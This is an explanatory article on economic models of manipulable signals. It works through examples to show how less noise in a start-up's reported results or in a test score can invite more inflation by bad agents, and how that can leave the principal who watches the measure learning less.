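# When more precise disclosure reduces learning: noise, transparency and the manipulation of monitored metrics

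## Signals, noise and manipulation: the basic ideas

Investors, examiners, lenders and regulators often have to judge someone whose quality they cannot see, so they rely on a measure such as a start-up's subscriber numbers, an exam result or a credit score. Economists model this as a game between a principal, who watches the measure and makes a decision, and an agent, the party she is judging. The agent knows his own quality, called his type, which stays fixed while she watches. The measure is called the signal. Part of it depends on the agent's type and actions, and the rest is noise. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) gives demand shocks and measurement errors as examples of noise in a start-up's reports. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) points out that noise can also come from the principal, for instance from the way she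 runs an interview or from inattention.

Agents can often raise the signal without raising the quality it is meant to show. A ride-hailing company can pad its user count with special promotions, and a job applicant can spend months practicing the kind of coding puzzles recruiters set. Such manipulation takes money or effort, and the principal does not see it.

When the noise shrinks, each reading becomes more informative, which should help the principal but also makes the reading more worth faking. Ekmekci and colleagues proved that in a long relationship between an investor and a start-up, the damage from extra faking can outweigh the gain in clarity. Si and Zhou proved something similar for one-off tests. Both results run against the presumption, supported by a solid theorem, that less noise helps the principal.

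### How a principal learns from a signal

Suppose half of all agents are good and half are bad. An honest good agent scores 10 points on average and an honest bad agent scores 0. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 points. The signal-to-noise ratio, written ψ, is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so here ψ = 10/5 = 2. Ekmekci and colleagues call a measure more transparent when this ratio is higher.

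The principal initially gives each type a 50% chance and revises that belief by Bayes' rule. In *The Value and Cost of Information*, Tamuz (2026) writes the logarithm of the principal's new odds as the logarithm of her old odds plus a term for how much likelier the reading is under one type than under the other. A reading of 8 is about 3.3 times as likely to come from a good type as from a bad one, so her belief that the agent is good rises from 50% to 77%. If the noise is halved to 2.5 points, which doubles ψ to 4, the same reading is about 120 times as likely to come from a good type, and her belief rises to 99%.

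Information is useful, in the sense that matters for her payoff, if it can change her decision. Suppose she has to approve or reject, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad for her. Her best rule is then to approve anyone who scores above the midpoint between the two averages, here 5 points. *Discriminant analysis in small and large dimensions* (2017) sets out this midpoint rule for any two equally likely groups with the same normal noise. A score of 9 instead of 6 shifts her belief but doesn't change her decision, because she approves either way.

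She makes a mistake when noise pushes a score past the midpoint, which is ψ/2 standard deviations from each average. Her error rate is therefore Φ(−ψ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that falls below x. This is about 31% at ψ = 1, 16% at ψ = 2 and 2% at ψ = 4. The same formula appears in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), for systems that identify people by voice.

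### Why precision cannot hurt when behaviour is fixed

None of this depends on the normal curve or on equal costs. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defined exactly what it means for one source of information to be better than another. He described a source, which he called an experiment, by a list of probability distributions, one for each possible state of the world. Source A is more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, a person using A can attain every pattern of expected losses attainable with B. Blackwell showed that A is more informative whenever someone who has A's result could produce B's by adding randomness of her own, which economists call garbling. He also proved the converse for two states, which covers the case of a good and a bad type.

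A principal with the precise measure (noise of 2.5 points) can add a random number with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points to the score. The result has exactly the same distribution as the coarse measure (noise of 5 points), so she can achieve anything with the precise measure that she could achieve with the coarse one. Since she can also use the precise score without adding noise, she can always do at least as well with the precise measure.

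Blackwell's test leaves many pairs of sources unranked. Tamuz gives the example of a yes-or-no test that is sometimes wrong. However rare its mistakes, it never dominates a measure with normal noise, because the measure is always better for some decision. In *Comparing Location Experiments* (1988), Lehmann argued that requiring one source to be better in every decision problem is too strict when the signal is a fixed value plus noise. He compared sources only on monotone problems, roughly those where a higher reading calls for a higher action. Under this weaker test, called the accuracy order, less noise means a better signal for a wide class of noise distributions. Approving or rejecting based on a score is a monotone problem. Si and Zhou write their signal as s = e + ε/ρ, where e is the agent's effort, ε is random noise and ρ is precision. If each type's effort stayed the same as ρ rose,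 Lehmann's result would guarantee that higher precision never made the principal worse off.

### What goes wrong when the agent responds

Blackwell's garbling argument requires the distribution of the signal in each state to be fixed, but agents may change their effort when the signal becomes more precise. Suppose the noise falls from 5 points to 2.5 and bad types react by inflating their scores. If the principal then adds random noise to what she sees, she gets a blurred version of the inflated signal rather than the old one. To recover the old signal, she would have to convince agents beforehand that she was going to blur their scores. That takes commitment, the power to bind oneself in advance, because once she had a precise score she would be strongly tempted to use it. Si and Zhou find that once agents respond in their model, neither Blackwell's order nor Lehmann's can in general rank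 the signals that the principal receives at different levels of precision.

To work out what the investor does receive, we need the idea of equilibrium. In equilibrium, each side does the best it can given its conjecture about the other, and both conjectures are correct. Ekmekci and colleagues show that, in their model, this rules out a bad type copying a good type perfectly. If the investor expected perfect copying, her belief would not change whatever the reports contained, so the bad type would do better to save himself the effort.

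Partial copying is another matter. Let a, the mimicking intensity, be the share of the gap that the bad type closes, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If the honest gap is μ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the bad type's average rises from 0 to aμ. The gap that remains is μ(1 − a), and dividing by σ gives the effective signal-to-noise ratio:

ψ(1 − a).

In the investor model, where reports arrive continuously, ψ(1 − a) determines how fast the investor learns. Her belief p that the agent is bad has volatility ψ(1 − a)p(1 − p), so it moves most when she is least sure and hardly moves when a is close to 1. In the one-off example, if the principal correctly allows for the inflation, her error rate becomes Φ(−ψ(1 − a)/2).

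When the two changes happen together, the noise halves, so ψ rises from 2 to 4, and bad types who used to be honest start closing 60% of the gap, so a rises from 0 to 0.6. Their average score is now 6, the midpoint moves up to 8, and the effective ratio is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The error rate is 21%, up from 16% with the noisier measure. A reading of 8 now leaves the principal's belief at 50%. The same reading raised it to 77% under the old noise, and would have raised it to 99% under the new noise if agents had stayed honest.

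The principal in this example knows how much bad types inflate and raises the bar to match, so the loss does not come from gullibility. If she had left the bar at 5, she would have approved about two thirds of the bad types, and her overall error rate would have been 34%. Even with the best bar, her error rate rises from 16% to 21% because the signal is worse.

She is worse off if the share of the gap left open, 1 − a, shrinks by a larger factor than ψ grows. If ψ doubles from a starting point of no manipulation, she breaks even when a rises to one half. For small changes, she is worse off if ψa′(ψ) > 1 − a, where a′(ψ) is the rate at which mimicking rises with ψ.

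There is good reason to expect some rise in manipulation as noise falls. With the bar at 5, six points of inflation lift a bad type's chance of approval from 16% to 58% under the old noise and from 2% to 66% under the new, so his gain is about half as large again. But this does not establish the figure of 0.6, which the example assumes. Once the principal moves the bar to 8, those six points raise his chance from almost nothing to 21%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on his costs and on how much he values approval, neither of which the example specifies. Had he closed only 30% of the gap, her error rate would have been 8% and she would have been much better off. A model has to derive the response from the agent's incentives, and the result can go either way. Si and Zhou also work through a case in which every type manipulates more as noise falls and the signal still becomes more informative.

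### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The idea that people spoil a measure by responding to it is much older than these models. Its best-known version comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was then advising the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper, which Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* traces to the Reserve Bank of Australia, he wrote, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The familiar slogan about a measure that becomes a target is a later paraphrase. Goodhart had seen such a collapse in Britain. Around 1970 he helped to estimate a seemingly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, and the Bank used that work to argue for lifting its controls on credit. Banks then competed hard for deposits, and the relationship broke down within a couple of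 years.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point in the 1970s about social statistics. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. He described factories that made the largest nails when their superiors judged output by weight, and the smallest when they judged it by number.

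Goodhart and Campbell both argue that a measure goes bad because people act on it, and neither law implies that a precise measure will fare worse than a crude one in the same use. The newer models add that claim. One of Campbell's cases comes close to illustrating it. Early in the Vietnam War, official estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and too large to believe, so the American military replaced them with a more conservative, checkable count of bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to judge individual units by the count, and units began to pursue bodies to count. The more verifiable figure did great harm, but its use in grading units had also raised what each unit stood to gain from a high number, so the case cannot show that verifiability was to blame.

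### Less noise, higher stakes, cheaper manipulation

An agent can be led to manipulate more by a fall in noise, by a rise in the stakes (he gains more from a better reading), or by a fall in the cost of manipulating, as when a coaching industry grows up around an exam. Discussions of gamed metrics tend not to distinguish these changes, but Ekmekci and colleagues do so in their model. In it, the bad type inflates his reports only if he is patient enough. He needs less patience when ψ rises, when the investor gets more frequent chances to pull out, or when continued funding becomes more valuable relative to the cost of inflating.

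These changes affect the principal differently. Higher stakes hurt her because they encourage manipulation without improving the honest signal. In the example with ψ = 2, if a larger prize leads bad types to close half the gap, the error rate rises from 16% to 31%. A higher cost of manipulation helps her because it lowers a and leaves ψ unchanged. Only a fall in noise both improves the honest signal and encourages manipulation, so a model is needed to determine whether she gains overall.

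Agents may also differ in how easily they can game a measure, regardless of their quality. Si and Zhou cite work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik in which such a signal carries more information about gaming ability and less about quality as the stakes rise or the signal becomes easier to manipulate. This can happen without any change in noise. It also makes real reforms harder to interpret, because they seldom change one thing at a time. If an education ministry introduces a more reliable exam and ties school funding to the results in the same year, it both reduces noise and raises the stakes. If the scores then become a poorer guide to what pupils know, observers can't tell from the scores alone which change was responsible.

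## An investor who watches a start-up's reported results

How much a bad type inflates his results depends on what he gains by it, which depends on how the principal interprets the results. Her interpretation in turn depends on how much inflation she expects. Ekmekci and colleagues solve for his inflation and her interpretation together, in a model where the principal is a venture capital investor and the agent is the founder of a start-up. The investor has to keep paying while she makes up her mind. Si and Zhou class the model as a reputation game because she learns gradually instead of deciding on the basis of one score.

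### The model

Results arrive continuously and add up to a running total X, which could be the number of subscribers. Over a short time dt, a good company adds

dX = μ dt + σ dB

and a bad company adds

dX = μa dt + σ dB.

The first term is steady growth and the second is noise. B is a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Its change over any period is normally distributed, with variance equal to the length of the period. The founder of a bad company can change his mimicking intensity a at any moment. The investor sees only X, so she can't tell growth from luck, or real growth from bought growth.

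The signal-to-noise ratio ψ = μ/σ is now defined per unit of time. Suppose the unit is a year and ψ = 1.5. After one year of honest reports, the average totals of good and bad companies differ by 1.5 standard deviations of the accumulated noise. After four years they differ by 3, because growth accumulates in proportion to time and noise only in proportion to the square root of time. An investor with honest founders and unlimited patience would therefore always learn the truth eventually, however noisy the reports.

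While the funding lasts, the founder of a bad company receives a flow of u + (1 − a)c. This is u if he copies a good company completely and u + c if he doesn't copy at all, because he then saves the cost c. When the funding stops, he gets nothing. He discounts the future at rate r₁, so a high r₁ means he is impatient. The founder of a good company has no decision to make, since his company grows at μ by itself.

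The investor can pull out only at random times, which arrive at an average rate λ, so λ = 2 means two chances a year on average. A decision to stop is final. Ekmekci and colleagues have in mind infrequent board meetings, or the wait for someone to buy the investor's shares. She discounts future payoffs at rate r₂. Her payoff is zero while she continues, positive if she stops funding a bad company and negative if she stops funding a good one. The reported results do not affect her payoff directly and matter to her only as information about the company. This is a reasonable simplification for an early funding round, when the company's value depends on whether the business can work and very little on this quarter's subscribers.

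The investor's payoffs, in which she earns money by walking away from a bad company, are shorthand for a more familiar story that Ekmekci and colleagues also describe. The investor pays running costs until some event reveals whether the business is profitable. She then receives a large sum if the company is good and nothing if it is bad. If she pulls out early, she saves the remaining costs but gives up the chance of the large sum.

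In an invented example, funding costs 0.5 a year, both sides discount at 10%, the revealing event comes after two and a half years on average, and a good company is then worth 2.5. Funding a bad company until the event loses the investor 1 in present value on average, and funding a good one gains her 1. Stopping is therefore worth 1 relative to continuing if the company is bad and −1 if it is good. The two versions are strategically equivalent as long as the discount rates in the short version, r₁ and r₂, include the rate at which the revealing event arrives. That rate is 0.4 a year here, so r₁ and r₂ are both 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

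### How reports move the investor's belief

The investor believes the company is bad with probability p. A good company grows at μ and a bad one at μa, so she expects growth of μ(1 − p + pa). After each report, she lowers p if the results are above that expectation and raises it if they are below.

The volatility of the investor's belief is ψ(1 − a)p(1 − p), where a is the mimicry she expects, since she cannot observe the actual amount. If p = 0.5 and ψ = 1.5, the standard deviation of the change in her belief over a month is about 11 percentage points when she expects no mimicry. It is about 2 points when she expects bad companies to close 80% of the gap.

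From her own point of view, p is no more likely to drift up than down; if she could predict which way her mind would change, she would have changed it already. The founder knows more than she does, and from his side there is a drift. It is simplest to write it for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which rise as she becomes more suspicious. For a bad company they change at an average rate of

ψ²(1 − a)[(1 − ã) − ½(1 − a)],

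where a is the mimicry she expects and ã is what the founder actually does. If he does just what she expects, the rate is ½ψ²(1 − a)², which is positive, so a bad company loses reputation on average. If he secretly copied a good company in full (ã = 1), the rate would be −½ψ²(1 − a)². That is the rate at which a good company gains reputation.

Each extra unit of actual mimicry slows the rise in suspicion by ψ²(1 − a). The return on inflating results therefore falls as the investor expects more of it and reaches zero at a = 1, so full mimicry cannot be part of an equilibrium. Ekmekci and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that, for any given set of parameters, mimicry stays below a ceiling that is less than 1, though it can be very close to 1. The reports therefore always contain some information, and the belief can reach any value between 0 and 1.

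### The equilibrium

Ekmekci and colleagues look for a Markov equilibrium, in which each side's actions depend only on the current belief p and not on how that belief was reached. Their first theorem proves that exactly one exists, given some smoothness conditions on the two sides' behaviour and payoffs. They don't rule out less smooth equilibria. Uniqueness also depends on the assumption that good companies have no choice to make. If a good founder could choose slower growth at no cost, the same equilibrium would still exist, but so would others. In one of them, neither type shows any growth and the investor ignores the reports.

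In equilibrium, the investor continues when her suspicion p is below a cutoff p* and stops at the first chance when p is above it. Whether the founder of a bad company inflates his results depends on his patience. If his discount rate r₁ is at or above a critical rate r*, he never inflates them. If r₁ is below r*, his mimicking intensity is zero while p is low, climbs to a peak exactly at p*, and then falls back to zero as p rises further.

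The paper's main numerical example has r₁ = r₂ = 0.5, λ = 2, ψ = 1.5, u = c = 1 and stopping payoffs of 1 and −1. Mimicry starts at p ≈ 0.195, the cutoff is p* ≈ 0.565, and mimicry ends at p ≈ 0.633. The intensities between those two points follow from the closed-form solution in the appendix. The last column is the growth the investor expects, as a share of a good company's growth.

| Belief that the company is bad (p) | Mimicking intensity (a) | Expected growth (share of μ) |
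|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.195 (mimicry starts) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.565 (cutoff) | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.633 (mimicry ends) | 0 | 0.37 |

While p is below 0.195, the founder of a bad company has a good reputation and doesn't inflate results. Only a long run of poor results would bring the investor near the cutoff, so a slightly better reputation is worth less to the founder than the cost of inflating.

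As p rises from 0.195 towards 0.565, the funding becomes less secure and he inflates the results more. Ekmekci and colleagues call this the "scramble-to-rescue" effect. He still inflates just after p passes the cutoff, because the investor has to wait for a chance to stop funding him, six months on average in this example, and a run of good results before then could still persuade her to continue.

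When p is above 0.633, his reputation is so bad that he has little hope of repairing it before the investor's next chance to stop. He stops paying for growth and collects the full u + c until the investor stops. So a bad company reports honestly both when its reputation is very good and when it is very bad. If the investor's chances to stop came more and more often, the upper end of the range in which he pays for growth would move down towards the cutoff, and in the limit he would stop paying as soon as p crossed the cutoff.

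With stopping payoffs of 1 and −1, the investor's expected gain from stopping is 2p − 1, so she breaks even at p = 0.5. Yet she waits until p reaches 0.565, where stopping would bring her 0.13 on average, because stopping is final and further reports may show that the company is good after all. At best, waiting would reveal at once that the company is bad, and she would collect 1 at the next chance to stop, which is worth only 0.8 now because of the delay. Once p reaches 0.9, stopping immediately is worth at least that much, so she has no reason to wait, whatever she expects to learn.

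The cutoff at which she stops lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and depends on how much she expects to learn from the reports. If bad companies never inflated their results and everything else stayed the same, the cutoff would be about 0.67. Mimicry lowers it to 0.565 because she learns less by waiting for more reports. A good company with unlucky results therefore loses its funding at a lower level of suspicion than it would without mimicry, although suspicion also builds more slowly.

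### Why mimicry peaks at the cutoff

A founder who inflates partially, with a somewhere between 0 and 1, must be indifferent between doing a little more and a little less. Write v for his expected payoff as a function of the investor's log-odds, and |v′| for how steeply it falls as she becomes more suspicious. The condition is then

r₁c = ψ²(1 − a)|v′|.

The left side is the cost of copying. It includes the factor r₁ because Ekmekci and colleagues measure payoffs as long-run averages. The right side is the gain, where ψ²(1 − a) is how much an extra unit of copying slows the rise in suspicion and |v′| is how much each unit of suspicion lowers his payoff. If the gain is below the cost even at a = 0, he doesn't inflate at all.

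Only a and |v′| vary in this condition, so mimicry must be highest where |v′| is largest, which Ekmekci and colleagues show is at the cutoff. Well below the cutoff, a small change in the investor's belief hardly affects how long the funding will last. Well above it, the founder expects to lose the funding whatever the investor thinks of the next report. At the cutoff, a small change in belief determines whether the investor will stop funding at the next chance.

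The founder's effort to inflate results at the cutoff depends on the investor's expectations as well as on the stakes. Suppose she expected bad founders to inflate their results only modestly there. She would then take good results as strong evidence of a good company, so the gain from inflating them would far outweigh the effort, and bad founders would inflate more than she expected. Her expectations match their behavior only when she expects so much inflation that she reads very little into good results, and the gain is just enough to justify the effort.

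In the example, a is about 0.83 at the cutoff, which reduces the effective signal-to-noise ratio ψ(1 − a) from 1.5 to 0.25. The investor's belief is about one sixth as volatile as it would be with honest reports. The upward drift in the log-odds for a bad company depends on the square of the ratio, so it is about 36 times slower. Reports are more informative when her belief is further from the cutoff, but each one is then less likely to change her decision.

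### How patient the founder has to be

To see where r* comes from, suppose the investor assumed that every report was honest. Her belief would then respond fully to results, and a founder could build a reputation quickly by inflating them. His gain would again be largest at the cutoff. Honesty is an equilibrium exactly when that largest gain is no greater than the cost of inflating. In the example, the gain would be about 1.03 and the cost is 0.5, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

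The critical rate r* is the discount rate at which the two are equal. Ekmekci and colleagues show that it is the only solution of

r*[√(1 + 8r*/ψ²) + √(1 + 8(r* + λ)/ψ²)] + λ[√(1 + 8r*/ψ²) + 1] = 4λ(u/c + 1).

In the example, this gives r* ≈ 1.47 a year. A founder with that discount rate values a payment due in one year at only 23% of the same payment today. A founder of ordinary patience has a much lower discount rate, and so inflates the results.

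The equation lets us quantify the three changes that draw less patient founders into inflating. If the investor's chances to stop double to four a year, r* rises to about 2.12, because the funding is less secure. If continued funding becomes twice as valuable relative to the cost of copying (u/c = 2), r* rises to about 2.27. Doubling ψ to 3 raises it to about 2.56, because the investor's belief then reacts more strongly to good results. But r* levels off as the chances to stop become more frequent, approaching 13.5 in this example as λ grows without bound.

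The investor's payoffs and patience do not appear in the equation. They affect the founder only by setting the cutoff at which she pulls out, and in log-odds his problem is the same wherever that cutoff is. If the cutoff moves, the whole hump moves the same distance and keeps its shape. A stricter or more lenient cutoff changes the beliefs at which founders inflate their results, but it can't stop them from doing so. Ekmekci and colleagues also use this property to prove that only one cutoff is consistent with equilibrium.

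In the venture-capital version, r₁ is the sum of the founder's own discount rate and the rate at which the revealing event arrives. Expecting the truth to come out sooner therefore affects him the same way as being more impatient. With his own rate at 10% a year and the other figures of the example unchanged, r₁ exceeds 1.47 if the revealing event arrives within about nine months on average, and bad founders would then report honestly throughout. If the event takes two and a half years, as in the example, they inflate heavily.

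### Why results improve just before the investor pulls out

An outside observer can't see a company's type or how much its founder inflates, but can forecast its growth. Someone who shares the investor's belief will forecast μ(1 − p + pa), which Ekmekci and colleagues call expected performance. As suspicion grows, two effects pull this forecast in opposite directions. The company is more likely to be bad, and bad companies grow more slowly, which lowers it. But below the cutoff, a bad company also inflates more as p rises, which raises it. A small increase in p changes the forecast by

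μ[pa′(p) − (1 − a)],

where a′(p) is the rate at which mimicry rises with suspicion. The forecast therefore goes up when pa′(p) is greater than 1 − a.

If founders are too impatient to inflate, only the first effect exists, and the forecast falls as suspicion grows. The example has both effects. At p = 0.25, pa′(p) is about 0.5 and 1 − a is about 0.89, so the forecast is still falling. It reaches its lowest point, 76% of a good company's growth, when p is around 0.35. It then rises to 91% at the cutoff, slightly higher than when the investor thought the company only 10% likely to be bad. Past the cutoff, both effects lower the forecast, which drops to 37% by the time mimicry ends.

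Ekmekci and colleagues prove in their second theorem that expected performance has this shape whenever bad founders inflate at all, as long as the investor's chances to stop are frequent enough. When chances are rarer, expected performance either has this shape or falls throughout, and it always has this shape if the founder is patient enough. One sufficient condition for the shape is that the founder's expected payoff at the cutoff is lower than u, the payoff he would get from permanent funding if he copied a good company all the time. His position at the cutoff is then precarious enough for the second effect to dominate. In the example, his payoff at the cutoff is about 0.63 and u is 1.

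This explains how a company can report excellent results while its investors trust it less and less. Suppose a company grows for a while at 85% of a good company's rate. At p = 0.35 the investor expected 76%, so the news reassures her. At the cutoff she expected 91%, so the same growth makes her more suspicious. She expects more at the cutoff because she knows that a bad company in that position would be working hard to inflate its numbers.

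In the abstract of the paper's published version, Ekmekci and colleagues (2022) predict that a spike in manipulation and in expected performance often comes before a termination or market crash. Both peak when the investor decides that she wants to leave, but she then has to wait for a chance to do so. If the wait is long and her suspicion keeps rising, the results may already be falling by the time the funding ends. A researcher who looked only at the last report before a termination could therefore miss the peak.

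Ekmekci and colleagues cite the collapses of Theranos, Luckin Coffee and WeWork as evidence, but say only that they seem consistent with the model. These cases can't test the model, because the companies became famous partly for their strong growth before they collapsed. A proper test would need to measure investors' suspicion over time alongside the reported results, and to include companies that turned out to be sound. In the model, the average growth of good companies stays at μ however suspicious the investor becomes. The whole rise comes from bad companies, whose average growth increases from zero at p = 0.195 to 83% of μ at the cutoff. If sound companies also reported faster growth whenever investors began to doubt them, there would have to be an explanation other than bad companies copying good ones.

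## What happens when the noise in the reports is removed

Some of the noise in a start-up's results comes from its market. If the investor knew how demand had changed across the industry last quarter, she could allow for it when reading the subscriber numbers and see the company's own growth more clearly. A rule that made start-ups disclose such details would raise the signal-to-noise ratio ψ, and so would a less volatile market. Ekmekci and colleagues raise ψ while holding the rest of their model fixed. They prove that if the investor has frequent enough chances to pull out, removing almost all the noise leaves her about as badly off as having no reports at all.

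### The least and the most that reports can be worth

Suppose first that the investor never receives any information. She then acts on her initial belief p that the company is bad. In the running example, stopping is worth 2p − 1 on average, which is 0.2 at p = 0.6. She has to wait for a chance to stop, which multiplies the value by λ/(r₂ + λ). With λ = 2 and r₂ = 0.5, this factor is 0.8, so her payoff is 0.16. At any belief, the no-information value is

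λ/(r₂ + λ) × max(0, 2p − 1).

The maximum is there because she continues, and gets zero, when p is below the break-even belief of 0.5.

Now suppose she learns the company's type at once. She stops funding a bad company at the first chance and keeps funding a good one, so she collects 1 with probability p. The full-information value is therefore λ/(r₂ + λ) × p, which is 0.48 at p = 0.6. Reports could add at most 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32 to her payoff at that belief.

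In equilibrium, her payoff is always strictly between the no-information and full-information values. She always learns something because bad founders never copy good companies perfectly, but the remaining noise keeps her from learning the truth immediately. When ψ is close to zero, the reports are almost pure noise, so her payoff is close to the no-information value. One might expect it to approach the full-information value as ψ grows without bound.

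### When clearer reports reveal the truth and when they don't

Whether this happens depends on how often she gets a chance to stop. The paper's third theorem compares λ, the rate at which those chances arrive, with the threshold r₁c/u, where r₁ is the founder's discount rate, c is what he saves by not copying, and u is what he earns while he copies in full.

If λ is below r₁c/u, the investor's payoff approaches the full-information value as the noise disappears. Her termination cutoff rises towards 1, because she learns the truth so quickly that she loses little by waiting until she is almost certain.

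If λ is above r₁c/u, her payoff falls to the no-information value, whatever her initial belief. Her cutoff falls to the break-even belief, the cutoff she would use if she expected to learn nothing more.

The threshold comes from the choice a bad founder faces when there is almost no noise. If he leaves any real part of the gap open, the investor notices almost immediately and decides to stop. Until her next chance to do so, he can give up copying and collect u + c. As a long-run average, this is worth

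r₁(u + c)/(r₁ + λ).

If he copies a good company completely and keeps the funding forever, he gets u. Copying is better when u(r₁ + λ) > r₁(u + c), which simplifies to λ > r₁c/u.

In the running example, exposure is worth 0.5 × 2/2.5 = 0.4 to him and copying forever is worth 1, so he copies. If the investor had a chance to stop only once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1), exposure would be worth 1.67 and he wouldn't copy.

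With r₁ = 0.5 and u = c = 1, the threshold is 0.5, or one chance every two years. The 2021 working paper gives 0.25 in a chart caption, and its proof sketch has u/c in one place instead of c/u. The full proof in the appendix uses c/u, which agrees with the comparison above. Neither slip affects the chart, because the two values it plots, λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, are on opposite sides of both 0.25 and 0.5.

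Bad founders may still inflate their results when λ is below the threshold, but only by a limited amount. At λ = 0.4, for example, the appendix implies that they close at most 78% of the gap, however little noise there is. The remaining 22% is a fixed shortfall in growth that becomes obvious once the noise is small enough. If λ is below about 0.17, they report honestly at every level of noise.

### What happens on the way to the limit

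The theorem covers only the limit as the noise approaches zero. To see what happens at higher noise levels, we can solve the model's equations for the running example, with λ = 2 and an initial belief of 0.6. The effective ratio in the table is ψ(1 − a) at the investor's cutoff, where mimicry is strongest.

| ψ | Mimicking intensity at the cutoff | Effective ratio at the cutoff | Investor's payoff if bad founders stayed honest | Investor's payoff in equilibrium |
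|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.215 | 0.192 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.279 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.321 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.378 | 0.161 |

Bad founders start to inflate their results when ψ reaches about 0.53. The investor's payoff keeps rising for a while after that, because the reports are still becoming more informative at beliefs some way from the cutoff. It peaks near ψ = 0.9 and then falls. At ψ = 3 she does no better than at ψ = 0.25, where the noise is twelve times as large. If the founders were honest, she would get more than twice as much.

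Doubling the ratio from 1.5, its value in the original example, to 3 is enough to make the reports almost worthless to her. Even at the best level of noise, they add only 0.032 to the no-information value, a tenth of what full information would add.

When λ is above the threshold, the investor's payoff exceeds the no-information value at every level of ψ, but approaches that value as ψ becomes very small or very large. Her payoff must therefore rise and later fall as ψ increases. Ekmekci and colleagues conclude that venture capitalists can do better with a start-up in a volatile market than with one in a calm market, and that rules requiring very precise disclosure may hurt the investors they are meant to help.

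But the proof doesn't show which level of noise is best. The figure of 0.9 is specific to this example and would change with the founder's costs or patience. To find the best level for a real start-up, an investor or regulator would need to know how much the founder values continued funding, what it costs him to inflate the results, and how heavily he discounts the future. Without some idea of these, they can't use the theorem to judge whether a particular disclosure rule goes too far. In the example, raising ψ from 0.25 to 0.9 would help the investor, but raising it from 0.9 to 3 would wipe out nearly all the benefit.

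### Why she learns nothing she can use

Ekmekci and colleagues split the change in the effective ratio ψ(1 − a) into a direct effect from the rise in ψ and an equilibrium effect from the fall in 1 − a as bad founders copy more. When ψ rises from 1.5 to 3, the direct effect alone would double the effective ratio. But 1 − a at the cutoff falls from about 0.167 to 0.004, so the effective ratio falls by a factor of about 22.

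The reason for such a large response is in the founder's indifference condition, r₁c = ψ²(1 − a)|v′|, where |v′| is how steeply his payoff falls as suspicion grows. Rearranging gives

ψ(1 − a) = r₁c/(ψ|v′|).

So the effective ratio shrinks as ψ grows, unless his payoff becomes flatter at least as fast. Whether it does depends on the investor's belief. When λ is above the threshold, there are three cases in the limit:

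- **At the cutoff**, the effective ratio goes to zero. A bad founder's payoff is close to u at any belief below the cutoff but clearly lower at the cutoff itself, so it has to drop over an ever narrower range of beliefs. It becomes steeper there, and the founder copies so intensively that the investor's belief almost stops moving.
- **Below the cutoff**, the effective ratio settles at a positive, finite number. His payoff is nearly flat here, and it flattens at about the same rate as ψ grows. In the example, the ratio approaches about 1.7 at p = 0.1, 0.8 at p = 1/3 and 0.3 at p = 0.45. An investor with almost noiseless reports therefore learns at the speed of someone reading quite noisy reports from honest companies.
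- **Above the cutoff**, the effective ratio grows without bound. Funding is likely to end soon, so bad founders leave part of the gap open and the investor sees it very quickly.

When the noise is almost gone, an investor who starts at p = 0.6 sees her belief jump almost at once, either to 1 or to about 0.5, where it gets stuck. Her belief can't rise or fall on average, so the chance of each jump follows from 0.6 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5. She learns that the company is bad with probability 0.2 and is left undecided with probability 0.8. The reports therefore expose a third of the bad companies, and the other two thirds remain mixed in with all the good ones.

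She learns from this, but it doesn't raise her payoff. She would have stopped funding the exposed companies anyway, because at p = 0.6 she was already going to stop at the first chance. At p = 0.5, stopping and continuing are both worth zero to her. Her payoff is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16, which equals the no-information value.

If she starts at p = 0.3, she learns gradually. Her belief may drift down towards zero or up towards 0.5, but it slows as it approaches 0.5 and never crosses it. She continues the funding throughout, as she would have without any reports.

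### How the proof works

The proof needs special methods because the founder's incentives change abruptly at the cutoff when the noise disappears. Its main tool is a result that Ekmekci and colleagues call the Learning Lemma. For any fixed shortfall from full copying, such as 10% of the gap, the share of discounted time that a bad founder spends at beliefs where he falls short by at least that much goes to zero as ψ grows without bound. So when ψ is very large, either he copies almost fully or the investor's belief moves away almost instantly.

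This is plausible because the investor learns quickly. If ψ = 100 and a bad founder closes 90% of the gap, as the investor expects, the log-odds that he is bad rise by ½ × 100² × 0.1² = 50 a year on average. At that rate, her belief that he is bad goes from 50% to 99% in about five weeks. The lemma holds for any strategy that depends only on the current belief, even one that is not part of an equilibrium.

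The rest of the argument has three steps, for the case where λ is above the threshold.

1. At any belief below the cutoff, a bad founder's payoff approaches u. It can't stay above u, because by the lemma he either copies almost fully, which earns him about u, or soon reaches the cutoff, where he does no better. It can't stay below u either, because he would then have too strong an incentive to copy for the indifference condition to hold.
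2. The relationship lasts almost for ever, in the sense that the founder's discounting makes its end negligible. He earns about u while the funding lasts and nothing afterwards, so his average payoff can be close to u only if the end is very distant. Good companies are even less likely to lose their funding.
3. The investor's cutoff falls to the break-even belief. Suppose it stayed higher, at 0.55 for example. At a belief of 0.53 she would then continue almost for ever and get about zero, although stopping at the next chance would bring her a positive payoff. She would be making a mistake, which equilibrium rules out.

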